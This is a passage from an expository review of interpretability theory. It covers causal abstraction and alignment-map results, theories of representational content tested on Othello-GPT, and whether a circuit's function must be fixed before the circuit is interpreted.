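A copying algorithm stores the first bit in B and then compares B with the second bit. A comparing algorithm stores in B whether the two bits are the same and then outputs B. If the base is 01 and the source is 10, the intervention produces the mixed pair (3, 2). The copying algorithm then outputs "same", because B holds the source's first bit, 1, which matches the base's second bit. The comparing algorithm outputs "different", because B records that the source's two bits differ.

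No normal run produces the pair (3, 2), so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activations that aren't already taken. The network fits the copying algorithm if the later layers produce "same" from those activations, and the comparing algorithm if they produce "different". A suitable destination can be chosen in this way for each of the 12 mixed pairs. In the other four cases, base and source are the same input, so the intervention changes nothing and the network's output is already right. Both algorithms therefore reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on all 16 combinations.

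The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough destinations, because inputs and interventions are countable, while uncountably many activations lead to any given output, since a small enough change to the activations doesn't change the network's top answer. In the example, the person filling in the table has to work out what the algorithm would answer in each mixed case, and the network only has to be able to give both answers. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting.

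### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one by comparing three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map changes the axes of the activation space, and a non-linear map is an invertible neural network.

The researchers first tested the task of comparing two pairs, using lists of four numbers as objects and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and scored them on 10,000 others. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately was substantially lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the two comparisons are harder to separate there. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so the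 difference between layers that had hinted at where the network keeps its variables disappeared.

The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on a network whose weights were still random, in a task where guessing gives about 50%. As training progressed, simpler maps reached higher scores too.

The results for indirect objects were more extreme. Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to choose between the two names in a sentence. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order Mary, John, John, Mary or Mary, John, Mary, John. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. After training, IIA was lower for the two smaller models, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the relevant information harder to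 extract.

The 410-million-parameter model began to do well on the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Five other training runs gave similar results, except that one model never learned the task and the researchers found no good map for another.

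### Where the right answers come from

The theorem can't explain the scores on untrained models, because it requires a network that gives the right output. In a normal run, nothing is exchanged, and the map cancels itself out:

φ⁻¹(φ(h)) = h

The model gives the same answer with or without the map. An untrained model choosing between two names should be wrong about half the time, while the algorithm is always right. Sutter and colleagues accept that an algorithm for a task can't be an abstraction of a network that fails at the task, however good the map is.

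IIA misses this failure because it scores only runs with an exchange. Each exchange creates a new combination of coordinates from the base and the source, and φ⁻¹ can send that combination to activations that produce the right name. Training rewards the map for doing this. Most plausibly, the map has learned to do the task itself, and the untrained model only converts its answer into output.

The theorem shows that unlimited maps make the definition too easy to satisfy when the network's outputs are correct. The experiments also reveal a problem with the score, which can be perfect even when the definition isn't satisfied. Researchers can easily address this second problem by reporting how often the network and the algorithm agree without any intervention, as Sutter and colleagues do. This would expose an untrained model, but it wouldn't help researchers choose between two algorithms for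 a task the model has learned.

### Tests on new names and new numbers

The training and test data for the indirect-object task had no sentences in common, but they used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm, even with complex maps. The trained model still reached 100% with non-linear maps and a fairly high score with linear ones. The map for the untrained model apparently depended on the particular names in its training data, whereas the trained model contained something that applied to names in general.

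An empty alignment can still do well on new inputs. In the task with pairs, the objects were random lists of numbers, so almost every test input was new, yet the untrained network scored over 80%. A sufficiently flexible map can learn to compare lists of numbers in general, and so do well on new lists while relying little on the network. A good score on new inputs is therefore more convincing when the same kind of map fails on an untrained network.

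For one algorithm, IIA stayed around 50% with every map. This algorithm copies the first of the four objects and then computes the answer in a single step, much like the copying algorithm in the two-bit example. The activations contained the information it needed, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs that the researchers checked had the same activations. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 examples reached more than 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it didn't get above 55% even on its training examples. The map had enough capacity to memorise a small table, but not the huge one that the proof describes.

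The network's activations help explain why this algorithm was so difficult. In the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs that agreed on both comparisons was about 0.0003, compared with about 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on at least one. The corresponding distances between the original inputs were 0.085 and 0.16. The network had moved objects with the same effect on the answer much closer together, so a map would have to magnify the tiny remaining differences to recover the first object. When maps have limited capacity, then, a poor score is still evidence about the network.

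Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly hard to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible maps of this kind fitted the other algorithms almost perfectly in trained networks. Learning the maps was also sometimes difficult in the language models. For the two smallest, it worked only with more precise arithmetic and a higher learning rate, and scores could stay low for a long time before suddenly rising. But Sutter and colleagues did find the maps in most cases.

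### Implementation without explanation

In their main reply, which doesn't depend on how hard the maps are to learn, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, in a minimal sense of "implements". With each map, a researcher can make the network behave as if one of the algorithm's variables had a different value, while leaving the other variables alone. If explaining a system means being able to control it and to answer questions about what would happen if it were different, they think each map provides everything an explanation needs. They deny only that every such implementation is a good explanation.

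Their two circuits for comparing pairs show how far this minimal sense goes. The three-gate circuit compares the two pairs in B₁ and B₂. In the second circuit, call the unused comparison of the first pair D₁ and the gate that computes the answer from all four inputs D₂. Nothing in this circuit compares the second pair separately, but B₂ can be calculated from D₁ and D₂:

B₁ = D₁

B₂ = same(D₁, D₂)

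This works because D₂ equals same(B₁, B₂), and comparing it with B₁ again recovers B₂. For example, the input 1, 1, 0, 1 gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so B₂ is 0, which is correct because the second pair differs. The translation is legitimate because no information is lost in either direction.

The translated interventions are less natural. Setting B₁ to 1 in the three-gate circuit means holding one gate at 1. To do the same in the other circuit, the researcher has to hold D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that outputs same(A₃, A₄), whatever the first pair is. To set B₁ to 0, the researcher has to hold D₁ at 0 and make D₂ output 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ and 0 when they match. The two circuits then agree, but the researcher has in effect built the missing comparison into D₂, just as the person with the table of mixed pairs supplied the answers.

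Geiger and colleagues think we feel that the second circuit doesn't really run the three-gate algorithm because of what we expect from a good explanation. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we then replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. If the child uses the three gates and can tell the arrows apart, only the input to B₂ changes, so we would expect the child to answer correctly. We have no such reason to expect a correct answer if the child handles all four objects together in one step.

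### Only linear maps?

If unlimited maps allow too much, the obvious restriction is to linear maps, which most work with DAS already uses. One argument for this is that later parts of a network can easily use linearly encoded information.

The best evidence in its favour comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to run a known algorithm. The task combined three comparisons, p, q and r, and the answer was yes if q was true and at least one of p and r was true. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", then joins them with "or". The other computes "p or r", then joins it to q with "and". The researchers trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's intermediate results in their second layer, and others to hold the second algorithm's results there.

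| Algorithm trained into the network | Kind of map | IIA for "(p and q) or (q and r)" | IIA for "q and (p or r)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| q and (p or r) | Linear | About 65% | About 100% |
| Either one | Non-linear | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps barely distinguished between the algorithms. However, the training method had assigned each intermediate result to its own group of neurons, which guaranteed that linear maps would find it. The experiment shows that linear maps can identify a linearly encoded algorithm, but it doesn't show that networks usually encode their algorithms this way.

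Some networks are known to encode variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, that encode a symbol's identity by the direction of an activation and its place in the sequence by the activation's size. Two symbols can then share a line, and no rotation separates them. They know of no pre-trained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but most searches have assumed linearity, which weakens this evidence.

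Circles, such as those that *Arithmetic in the Wild* found in a language model's addition, are not clear exceptions to the restriction. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation of the activation space can isolate. The angle is a non-linear function of the plane's two coordinates, but the restriction applies to how researchers separate one variable from the others, not to how they then read its value. Geiger and colleagues also point to two 2026 papers, by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues, for examples of more complex geometries that models develop naturally. They expect that theories of implementation will have to deal with these geometries.

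Linear maps can also be too permissive. In some of the Pythia experiments, their IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps appealing because the maps' scores rose roughly with the model's performance, but admit that they can't support this intuition with an argument. They recommend requiring linear maps only when researchers have reason to believe the variables are linearly encoded.

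### Simpler maps and more natural parts

A less rigid rule would be to allow any map but prefer simpler ones. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself, so its success doesn't show that the network computed it. Researchers proposed checking how much a probe could memorise, weighing its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the probe and its errors could be. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the debate.

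Which algorithm fits best can also depend on how simple the maps are required to be. In networks trained on the task with p, q and r but free to find their own method, "q and (p or r)" scored higher with linear maps, especially in later layers. Small non-linear maps with a single layer fitted "(p and q) or (q and r)" almost perfectly, but never quite fitted the other algorithm in the second layer. Ten-layer maps fitted both. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network first encoded "p and q" and "q and r" linearly and later moved to a non-linear code. A researcher who tried only one kind of map would not have seen that the result depended on that choice.

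Another proposal is that a variable must correspond to a natural part of the system. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but identity maps, which match variables to individual neurons, generally had the lowest scores, and trained networks tend to spread information over many neurons. Ma and Kanai require a choice of variables to make predictions that hold under intervention. The maps in the theorem meet this requirement, because every intervention has exactly the predicted effect. They would fail only if researchers limited the interventions in advance, for instance to changes that don't depend on knowing the desired answer. Geiger and colleagues point out that such a limit needs some justification beyond predicting and controlling what an intervention does.

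Some philosophers would instead rely on what the internal states represent, as Shagrir does for his three-state device. Fixing what the inputs and outputs represent isn't enough, since the theorem already holds them constant. What the internal states represent would have to be determined independently of the proposed algorithm, because otherwise each algorithm that fits the network would have its own interpretation of those states.

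### Predicting what the network will do

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a mapping by what it helps researchers predict, including what a system will do after further training and how it will handle tasks like summarising a text, which have no complete list of cases. An algorithm helps with such predictions only if the system itself assigns new inputs to the right variables, which is unlikely when a variable exists only in an elaborate recoding.

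Their main example, comparing prices in different currencies, comes from a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that used only linear maps. The language models had to say whether a price lay between two others. Locating the algorithm's variables helped with predictions even on variants that could mislead other methods. Roughly, the models succeeded when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

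This is a harder test than measuring IIA on new inputs because the predictions concern the model's normal behaviour. Nobody exchanges activations in a normal run, so the map cannot supply the right answer. The map could still be a powerful probe that predicts success or failure in some other way. To support a claim about the algorithm, the predictions should follow from the algorithm's steps. For example, if a model compares a price with the lower limit and then with the upper one, a failure to read the upper limit should cause errors only with prices above the lower limit.

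The test also depends on which inputs count as new. The map for the untrained Pythia model worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. In the trained model, linear and non-linear maps both worked even on new names, so the test didn't distinguish them. Researchers can choose inputs on which two algorithms, or two maps, make different predictions, but they first have to say which inputs the claimed algorithm is supposed to cover. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and the task, and think finding it will require knowing how the system learns.

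## What would make a state inside a circuit represent something?

If something other than the proposed algorithm determined what a network's internal states represent, researchers could use it to choose among the algorithms that fit. A theory of content is an account of what determines this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle, and the second is the content it represents. Experiments on circuits manipulate vehicles, so a theory of content has to explain why a vehicle represents one thing rather than another.

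In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation between input and output, and in that sense every internal state is one. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for a state that stands for something and guides behaviour accordingly.

### A network trained on Othello

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that at least one of the opponent's discs lies in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The written record of a game lists where the players placed their discs, but not which discs changed colour.

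In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of these lists, without describing the board or the rules. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that up to 99.99% of its moves were legal. Li and colleagues also trained it on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games, and 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. Yetman concludes that the network doesn't rely on a look-up table of memorised games, because a table would have no entries for games missing from the training data.

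*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or blank from the activations alone, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because a powerful probe might have worked out the board itself, Li and colleagues also changed the activations to match a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even if they were illegal on the real one. Changing the activations also worked for boards that no legal game can reach.

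The probes were non-linear, and Li and colleagues thought the network's encoding of the board was too. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that linear probes can read the squares if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

| Moves so far | Next to move | Disc on E5 | Disc on D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
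| None | Black | White, theirs | White, theirs |
| F5 | White | Black, theirs | White, mine |
| F5 D6 | Black | Black, mine | White, theirs |
| F5 D6 C3 | White | Black, theirs | Black, theirs |

The first move turns the disc on E5 black, but the disc remains "theirs" because it is now White's turn. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's. Working out the colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is is a form of XOR, which no weighted sum can compute. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even when the activations contain all the information needed to determine it.

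How the network computes the board state is less clear. In a 2024 interim report, researchers working with Nanda found evidence that it uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than one compact procedure. The network could still represent the board this way, since the rules are about which discs are on which squares. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention tests by Vafa and colleagues, which build on a theorem about formal languages. If two lists of moves lead to the same position with the same player to move, the same continuations should be legal after both. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did well on earlier tests could still differ in how coherent their internal models were.

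### Information

Suppose researchers have found the state that a linear probe reads as "the disc on E5 is theirs". The simplest theory is that this state represents whatever it carries information about. With R for the state and z for some feature of the game, Yetman gives the standard measure of information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z beforehand, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A successful probe shows that the difference, H(z) − H(z | R), is above zero. But information alone doesn't give a state one definite content, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the concept of representation. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about an edge in the image,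 a boundary between objects and an element of a texture.

The E5 state has the same problem. The player who moved last is usually the opponent of the player who moves next, so "the disc belongs to the next player's opponent" and "the disc belongs to the player who moved last" are usually true in the same positions. But a player with no legal move has to pass, which a list of moves doesn't record. The other player then moves twice in a row, and one description is true while the other is false.

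A network might handle passes badly, so that its E5 state always matches whether the last player owns the disc there. If 20 of 1,000 test positions follow a pass and each player owns the disc equally often, the state carries 1 bit of information about whether the last player owns it and about 0.86 bits about whether the next player's opponent does. The theory in its simplest form therefore allows both as the state's content. If we instead choose the feature about which the state carries the most information, the state represents whether the last player owns the disc, and it is never wrong.

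We can't tell from correlations alone when a state misrepresents its cause. This is a version of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog but that a horse can also cause in poor light. We want to say that the state is mistaken when a horse causes it. But the state also correlates with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if that is what it represents, it is correct in both cases.

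Fred Dretske tried to allow for error in his informational theory of content. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise him, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be false later. This doesn't help decide between the two contents if the training games included no passes, because both would have fitted equally well throughout learning.

Researchers can distinguish some candidates by probing positions where the candidates differ, such as those after a pass, but there are always more candidates. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of chance correlations between activations and possible target properties grows with a model's size.

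### The purpose of the state

According to teleosemantic theories, which borrow the notion of purpose from biology, a state represents what it has the purpose of responding to or of helping other parts of the system deal with. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training can take the place of natural selection for language models, because it keeps the weights that reduce the model's prediction errors. The comparison is loose, because gradient descent changes a single network step by step instead of choosing among competing ones. But in both cases, the system's history explains why it has the state.

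Karen Neander's version concerns how the state is produced. Her example is a perceptual state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving things and helped toads catch flies. On her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving, so it is not wrong when something other than a fly fits that description. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the parts of the system that use the state, and asks what has to be true for that use to succeed.

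The two approaches may assign different contents to the E5 state. The later layers use the state to raise the scores of moves that would trap the disc on E5. This reduces errors only if the disc belongs to the next player's opponent, so on Millikan's approach the state represents that it does. On Neander's approach, the content depends on what training adapted the earlier layers to respond to, which might be the last player's ownership of the disc or just a pattern in the list of moves. After a pass, the badly trained network's state would be false by Millikan's standard but could be true by Neander's.

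Researchers could investigate this by training one network on games with many passes and another on games with none, then comparing how the E5 state develops. If the state follows the next player's opponent in the first network and the last player in the second, the comparison would show which differences affect training. The theory might still not determine which content the state has in the second network, because both would explain equally well why the state reduced errors.

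Accidental copies are as awkward for these theories as they were for the account of computation by purpose. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning accidentally creating "Swampman", a perfect copy of a person. On the classical theories, Swampman's brain states represent nothing. According to Landau and Keren, the philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees that this is true when Swampman first appears, but thinks its states begin to represent things once it learns from successes and failures.

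### Success at a task

Shea's own account starts with a task that a system performs. Internal states help the system perform the task because they stand in exploitable relations to the world and take part in internal processes that use those relations. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies some of these ideas to language models. As Harding describes Shea's account, the task must be a robust behaviour that natural selection or learning has stabilised, and a state represents a condition if its information about that condition helps to explain the system's success.

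Othello-GPT's task is to produce legal moves after many different games, and the result with a quarter of the game tree missing is good evidence that this behaviour is robust. The E5 state's correlation with the next player's opponent helps to explain why moves through E5 are legal. Its correlation with the last player explains this only when the last player is also the next player's opponent. Shea's account therefore favours the same content as Millikan's approach, but it does so based on what explains the model's success rather than on why training preserved a part.

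Researchers can test this explanation by weakening the correlation, setting the E5 state wrongly in a tenth of all positions. If the explanation is right, the network should make more illegal moves on lines through E5 and about as many as before elsewhere. If illegal moves increase equally all over the board, the intervention has probably caused general damage.

A system can exploit relations other than correlation. A map works because the distances between its symbols correspond to the distances between places. Patel and Pavlick found something similar when they tested how GPT-3 named colours. Yetman reports that, after examples from one part of the spectrum, the model's top three answers included the right name for a colour from another part 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they systematically rotated the pairings of colour codes and names, which preserved the relations between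 colours, and 13% when they shuffled the pairings randomly. The model apparently relied on how the colours were related, not just on memorised pairs.

However, the same relations can hold between different things, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged, and every legal game remains legal if we rename the squares to match (F5 becomes C4, for example). The same is true of reflecting the board across either long diagonal. A set of 64 states that matches the board's structure therefore matches it in four ways. In two of them, the E5 state represents E5, and in the other two it represents D4. We need the states' connection to the tokens to choose between these, because a move written "F5" in the training games affects the disc on E5, not the one on D4.

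### Conceptual role

According to conceptual role theories, a state's content depends on how it interacts with inputs, outputs and other states. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, an algorithm compares two pairs of objects. If two of the inputs stand for faces, the variable that compares them represents whether their expressions are the same, because of its place in the algorithm. When a network implements the algorithm, the state that corresponds to the variable inherits this content. Geiger and colleagues don't claim that content depends only on causal role.

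For the E5 state to represent ownership of the disc, any move that gives the disc to the next player's opponent should switch the state on, and any move that takes the disc away from that opponent should switch it off. The state should also affect every move that could trap the disc. To test this, researchers would have to patch the state in many positions, not just check that it has some effect.

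If the network relies on many local rules, it might lack the rule for one of the eight directions that lead away from E5. We could then say that the state represents the disc's ownership but the network fails to use it in that direction. We could also say that the state has a narrower content, the disc's ownership as it bears on the other seven directions. Geiger and colleagues take the second option for a child who can compare faces but not arrows, and say that the child's internal state represents sameness only within a limited domain. But we could account for any gap in a network's abilities by narrowing the content we assign to its states.

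The state's causal role also affects whether it is a description. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes what a system represents from its attitude to it, such as believing it or having it as a goal. If the E5 state only raises the scores of certain moves, it could just as well be an instruction to favour those moves as a description of the board. If later layers also use it to work out what happens to the disc after the next move, a description is more plausible. A single patching experiment that raises one score doesn't distinguish the two.

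### Content as a gloss

On Frances Egan's view, the explanation of the network is mathematical. Certain layers compute a function from one list of numbers to another, and this function explains why an activation raises the score of F5. "The disc on E5 is theirs" is a gloss that connects the calculation to Othello, the game we are interested in. If the same network received the same numbers in a device unrelated to Othello, the mathematical explanation would still hold, but the gloss would be useless.

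On Egan's view, researchers can test whether a formula for the later layers predicts the scores, including after interventions, but they can't show by experiment that "the next player's opponent" is the true gloss and "the last player" a false one. The choice also depends on what they want to explain. "The next player's opponent" is convenient for explaining illegal moves after a pass, since it describes the state as wrong, while "the last player" is more convenient for predicting the state.

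In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects that even if content is something theorists attribute, they still need to explain which physical systems are eligible for it. The objection is fair, since nobody would say that a cooling stone represents an Othello board. Egan's view makes the choice between contents less worrying, but it doesn't by itself determine which systems can have content.

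### Three conditions and three kinds of experiment

Harding stays neutral between these theories and asks how researchers could test three conditions that many philosophers accept in some form. She treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

Harding divides a network at one layer. The earlier layers turn an input s into activations h(s), and the later ones turn h(s) into an output. The vehicle is the pattern of activations across all the inputs in a task.

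| Condition | Experiment | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about a property | Train a probe to predict the property | Probes read the squares with 1.7% error |
| Use: the network uses this information for its task | Change or remove the information and measure the output | Changing the board in the activations changes the predicted moves |
| Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property | Set them wrongly, and analyse cases where they are wrong without interference | The network can be made to predict moves that are illegal on the real board |

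The use condition is hard to test because an intervention should remove the information in the form the later layers rely on and leave everything else unchanged. Williams and colleagues report Harding's objection to iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly removes the directions that let a linear probe predict a property. Harding argues that the method can't distinguish the proposed content from other contents confounded with it. If applied to the E5 state, the method might remove information about both the last player and the next player's opponent. Worse performance would then show that the network needed something in those directions, but not which of the two contents it needed.

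Harding includes misrepresentation in her criteria for representation because researchers want to explain why models fail. Her example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, supposedly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state in the model can represent a noun as a verb.

Yetman rejects this condition. He proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

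- It carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman argues that the correctness of a representation doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A driver with a good map of Toronto will get lost if they hold it the wrong way round, and a driver who uses only the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. He also thinks Harding is mistaken to define representation relative to one task, because a map should help to explain any journey across the city.

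The map examples show that correctness has to work together with a procedure, but they don't show that a map could represent a city without being able to misrepresent it. Yetman's conditions rule out many unused correlations. His map carries information about the factory's ink, but he does nothing with that information, so the map doesn't represent it. The conditions are less useful when two contents almost always occur together. In games without passes, behaviour related to the next player's opponent is also behaviour related to the last player, so the E5 state seems to meet all four conditions for both contents.

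### Why misrepresentation is hardest to establish

Researchers can easily produce a false state by intervening on the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states Harding's third condition as the requirement that patching in information from another input should predictably make the model more likely to mistake the present input for one with the property. The condition is met if researchers switch on the E5 state when the disc is "mine" and the network then outputs a move to trap the player's own disc.

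But Harding wanted to explain failures that happen without any intervention. To do that, researchers first have to find a state that is wrong, and a probe's mistakes are weak evidence of one. An error rate of 1.7% over 64 squares means about one wrong square per position, yet only about one in 10,000 of the network's moves was illegal. Some of the probe's mistakes may concern squares that don't affect the chosen move, and in others the probe may be misreading a correct state. Stronger evidence of misrepresentation would be an illegal move that would have been legal on the board as the probe read it. The evidence would be stronger still if correcting the state led the network to choose a legal move.

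Even then, another description of the network may remove the error. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that almost fits the algorithm for comparing pairs, but treats two different inputs as the same. Judged by that algorithm, the network seems to misrepresent those inputs. But we can write a second algorithm that includes the exception and agrees with the network on every input. If content comes from the algorithm that the network implements, the state now represents "the same, or this particular pair", and it is correct.

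The imagined Othello network shows the effect on the E5 state in its 1,000 test positions:

| Algorithm | Content of the E5 state | State correct | State wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap the discs of the next player's opponent | The disc belongs to the next player's opponent | 980 | 20 |
| Trap the discs of the last player | The disc belongs to the last player | 1,000 | 0 |

The algorithm in the second row scores higher on measures of how well an algorithm fits a network, such as interchange intervention accuracy. This problem isn't specific to one measure, because the closer an algorithm comes to reproducing everything the network does, the fewer failures remain that we could explain as misrepresentations. The illegal moves are still illegal, because the rules of Othello don't depend on the network. But under the second algorithm, they result from a procedure that doesn't suit positions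 after a pass, rather than from a false state.

This resembles the problem with GPT-J's sums, which count as errors only if addition is the standard. The task can supply a standard for outputs, but nobody specified in advance what an internal state should be, so its standard has to come from somewhere else. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require favoring some algorithms over others that fit better.

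One of the two reasons they suggest for doing so is correction. If a larger system treats certain responses as errors and moves away from them, the network is moving towards an algorithm that it doesn't yet implement perfectly. Researchers could test this in the Othello network by continuing to train it on games with passes. If the E5 state gradually came to follow the next player's opponent, this would support treating the earlier states as mistakes. But once training stops, a network has no such process unless it can correct itself during a game.

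The other reason is simplicity, since simpler algorithms may better predict what a network will do. This reason works well for scattered errors. If the E5 state were wrong in 20 positions that had nothing in common, an algorithm with 20 exceptions would be complicated and would probably fail to predict the next error, so it would be better to use the ordinary rule and call the 20 cases misrepresentations. The reason works less well for the passes, because "the last player" is as simple as "the next player's opponent" and also predicts future errors. In that case, simplicity and prediction favour the content on which the state is correct.

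Harding's account, following Shea, gives a different answer for the passes. A state is incorrect if it leads the later layers to treat an input as though it had a property that it lacks, judged by the task. After a pass, the E5 state leads the later layers to treat the next player's own disc as the opponent's, so it is incorrect, however regularly this happens. For Harding, the state could be incorrect even if the earlier layers worked normally and only the kind of input had changed, though she notes that theorists like Neander usually deny that such cases are misrepresentations. Error analysis can show whether mistakes are scattered or systematic and whether they disappear when the state is corrected, but which of them are false representations still depends on the theory.

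### Do content and algorithm depend on each other?

The last problem is that this explanation may be circular. Suppose we say that the E5 state represents a disc because of its role in an algorithm that tracks the board. We then need a reason to attribute this algorithm to the network rather than one of the many others that fit under a flexible enough alignment map. If our reason is that the network's states represent squares, we are assuming the content that the algorithm was supposed to determine.

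According to Geiger and colleagues, an algorithm divides the network into variables, and a state's content depends on which variable it corresponds to. Looser limits on alignment maps therefore allow more claims about representation as well as more algorithms. Some philosophers, including Shagrir and Sprevak, would instead use content to limit which computations a system counts as performing.

One way to avoid the circularity is to define implementation without content, as Geiger and colleagues do with their causal definition. But then content can no longer be expected to reduce the number of algorithms. Geiger and colleagues also say that content based purely on causal role won't be enough to predict behaviour on new inputs.

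A state's content could come from the task, the training history or relations to the input. It would then be perhaps only partly independent of the algorithm, because Shea's account includes the internal processes that use the state, and Millikan's requires us to know which parts use it and for what. Researchers can still collect basic evidence of use before they decide what the state represents. For example, they can record that changing certain activations raised an Othello model's score for the move F5 without deciding whether those activations represent a disc, a list of moves or an instruction.

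A third possibility is to work out the algorithm and the contents of its states together. Chalmers compares interpretability to a project that David Lewis called "radical interpretation". Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. We have to propose all three together and check the whole proposal against the facts, because we can't settle any one of them first. The results for small XOR networks give reason to expect that several combinations of algorithm and contents will fit the same circuit.

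Wu thinks teleosemantics and other major theories face a deeper version of the problem. She argues that they explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything using concepts that apply only to systems that already do. Her argument concerns the origin of representation, which she separates from what a given representation is about. If we already accept that the tokens stand for moves in a game, her argument matters less for deciding which of two contents the E5 state has.

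Some experiments can distinguish between combined accounts of what a network's states represent and what its later layers do with them. On one account, the states represent squares, and the later layers apply the rules of Othello to them. On another, the states represent groups of move lists, and the later layers look up which moves may follow. The two are very hard to separate in ordinary games, because the moves determine the board. Li and colleagues' experiments can separate them because they used boards that no legal game can reach. The rules still determine which moves are legal on such a board, and the network predicted those moves. But no list of legal moves leads to that board, so the second account gives no reason to expect those predictions.

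## Must the function be fixed before a circuit is interpreted?

Researchers who want to work out a circuit's algorithm and contents together must still choose where to start. Marr recommended starting with the function. Many circuit researchers start with the parts and expect the function to become clear later, and others go back and forth between the two. The choice can affect the result. A researcher who starts with the wrong function may still find parts that seem to perform it, and one who starts with the parts may not know which of their many effects to explain.

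### Starting with the function

According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), Marr used the analogy of bird flight to argue for starting with aerodynamics, not with the material of feathers. A feather is light, stiff, colourful and warm, and only a theory of how wings produce lift shows which of these properties matter for flying. An attention head likewise changes the scores of thousands of tokens, and a researcher needs some idea of what the head is for to decide which changes to explain. He, Achterberg and colleagues add that some rules can't be discovered by studying one part alone. Birds in a flock, for example, may steer towards the average heading of their neighbours.

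*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the study of speech. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech-processing circuits were, but they understood what each region contributed only after someone had proposed which steps the task requires.

Vilas and colleagues see a similar problem in research on how language models recall facts. Experiments had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but a later study found that researchers couldn't use this to determine where to intervene to change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had guessed what the layers do without spelling out the steps that lead to the answer. If so, the case shows that researchers can't infer a function from a location, but not that they have to know the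 function before they look for the location.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested popular neuroscience methods on a device that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, which let them record and change the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, all video games.

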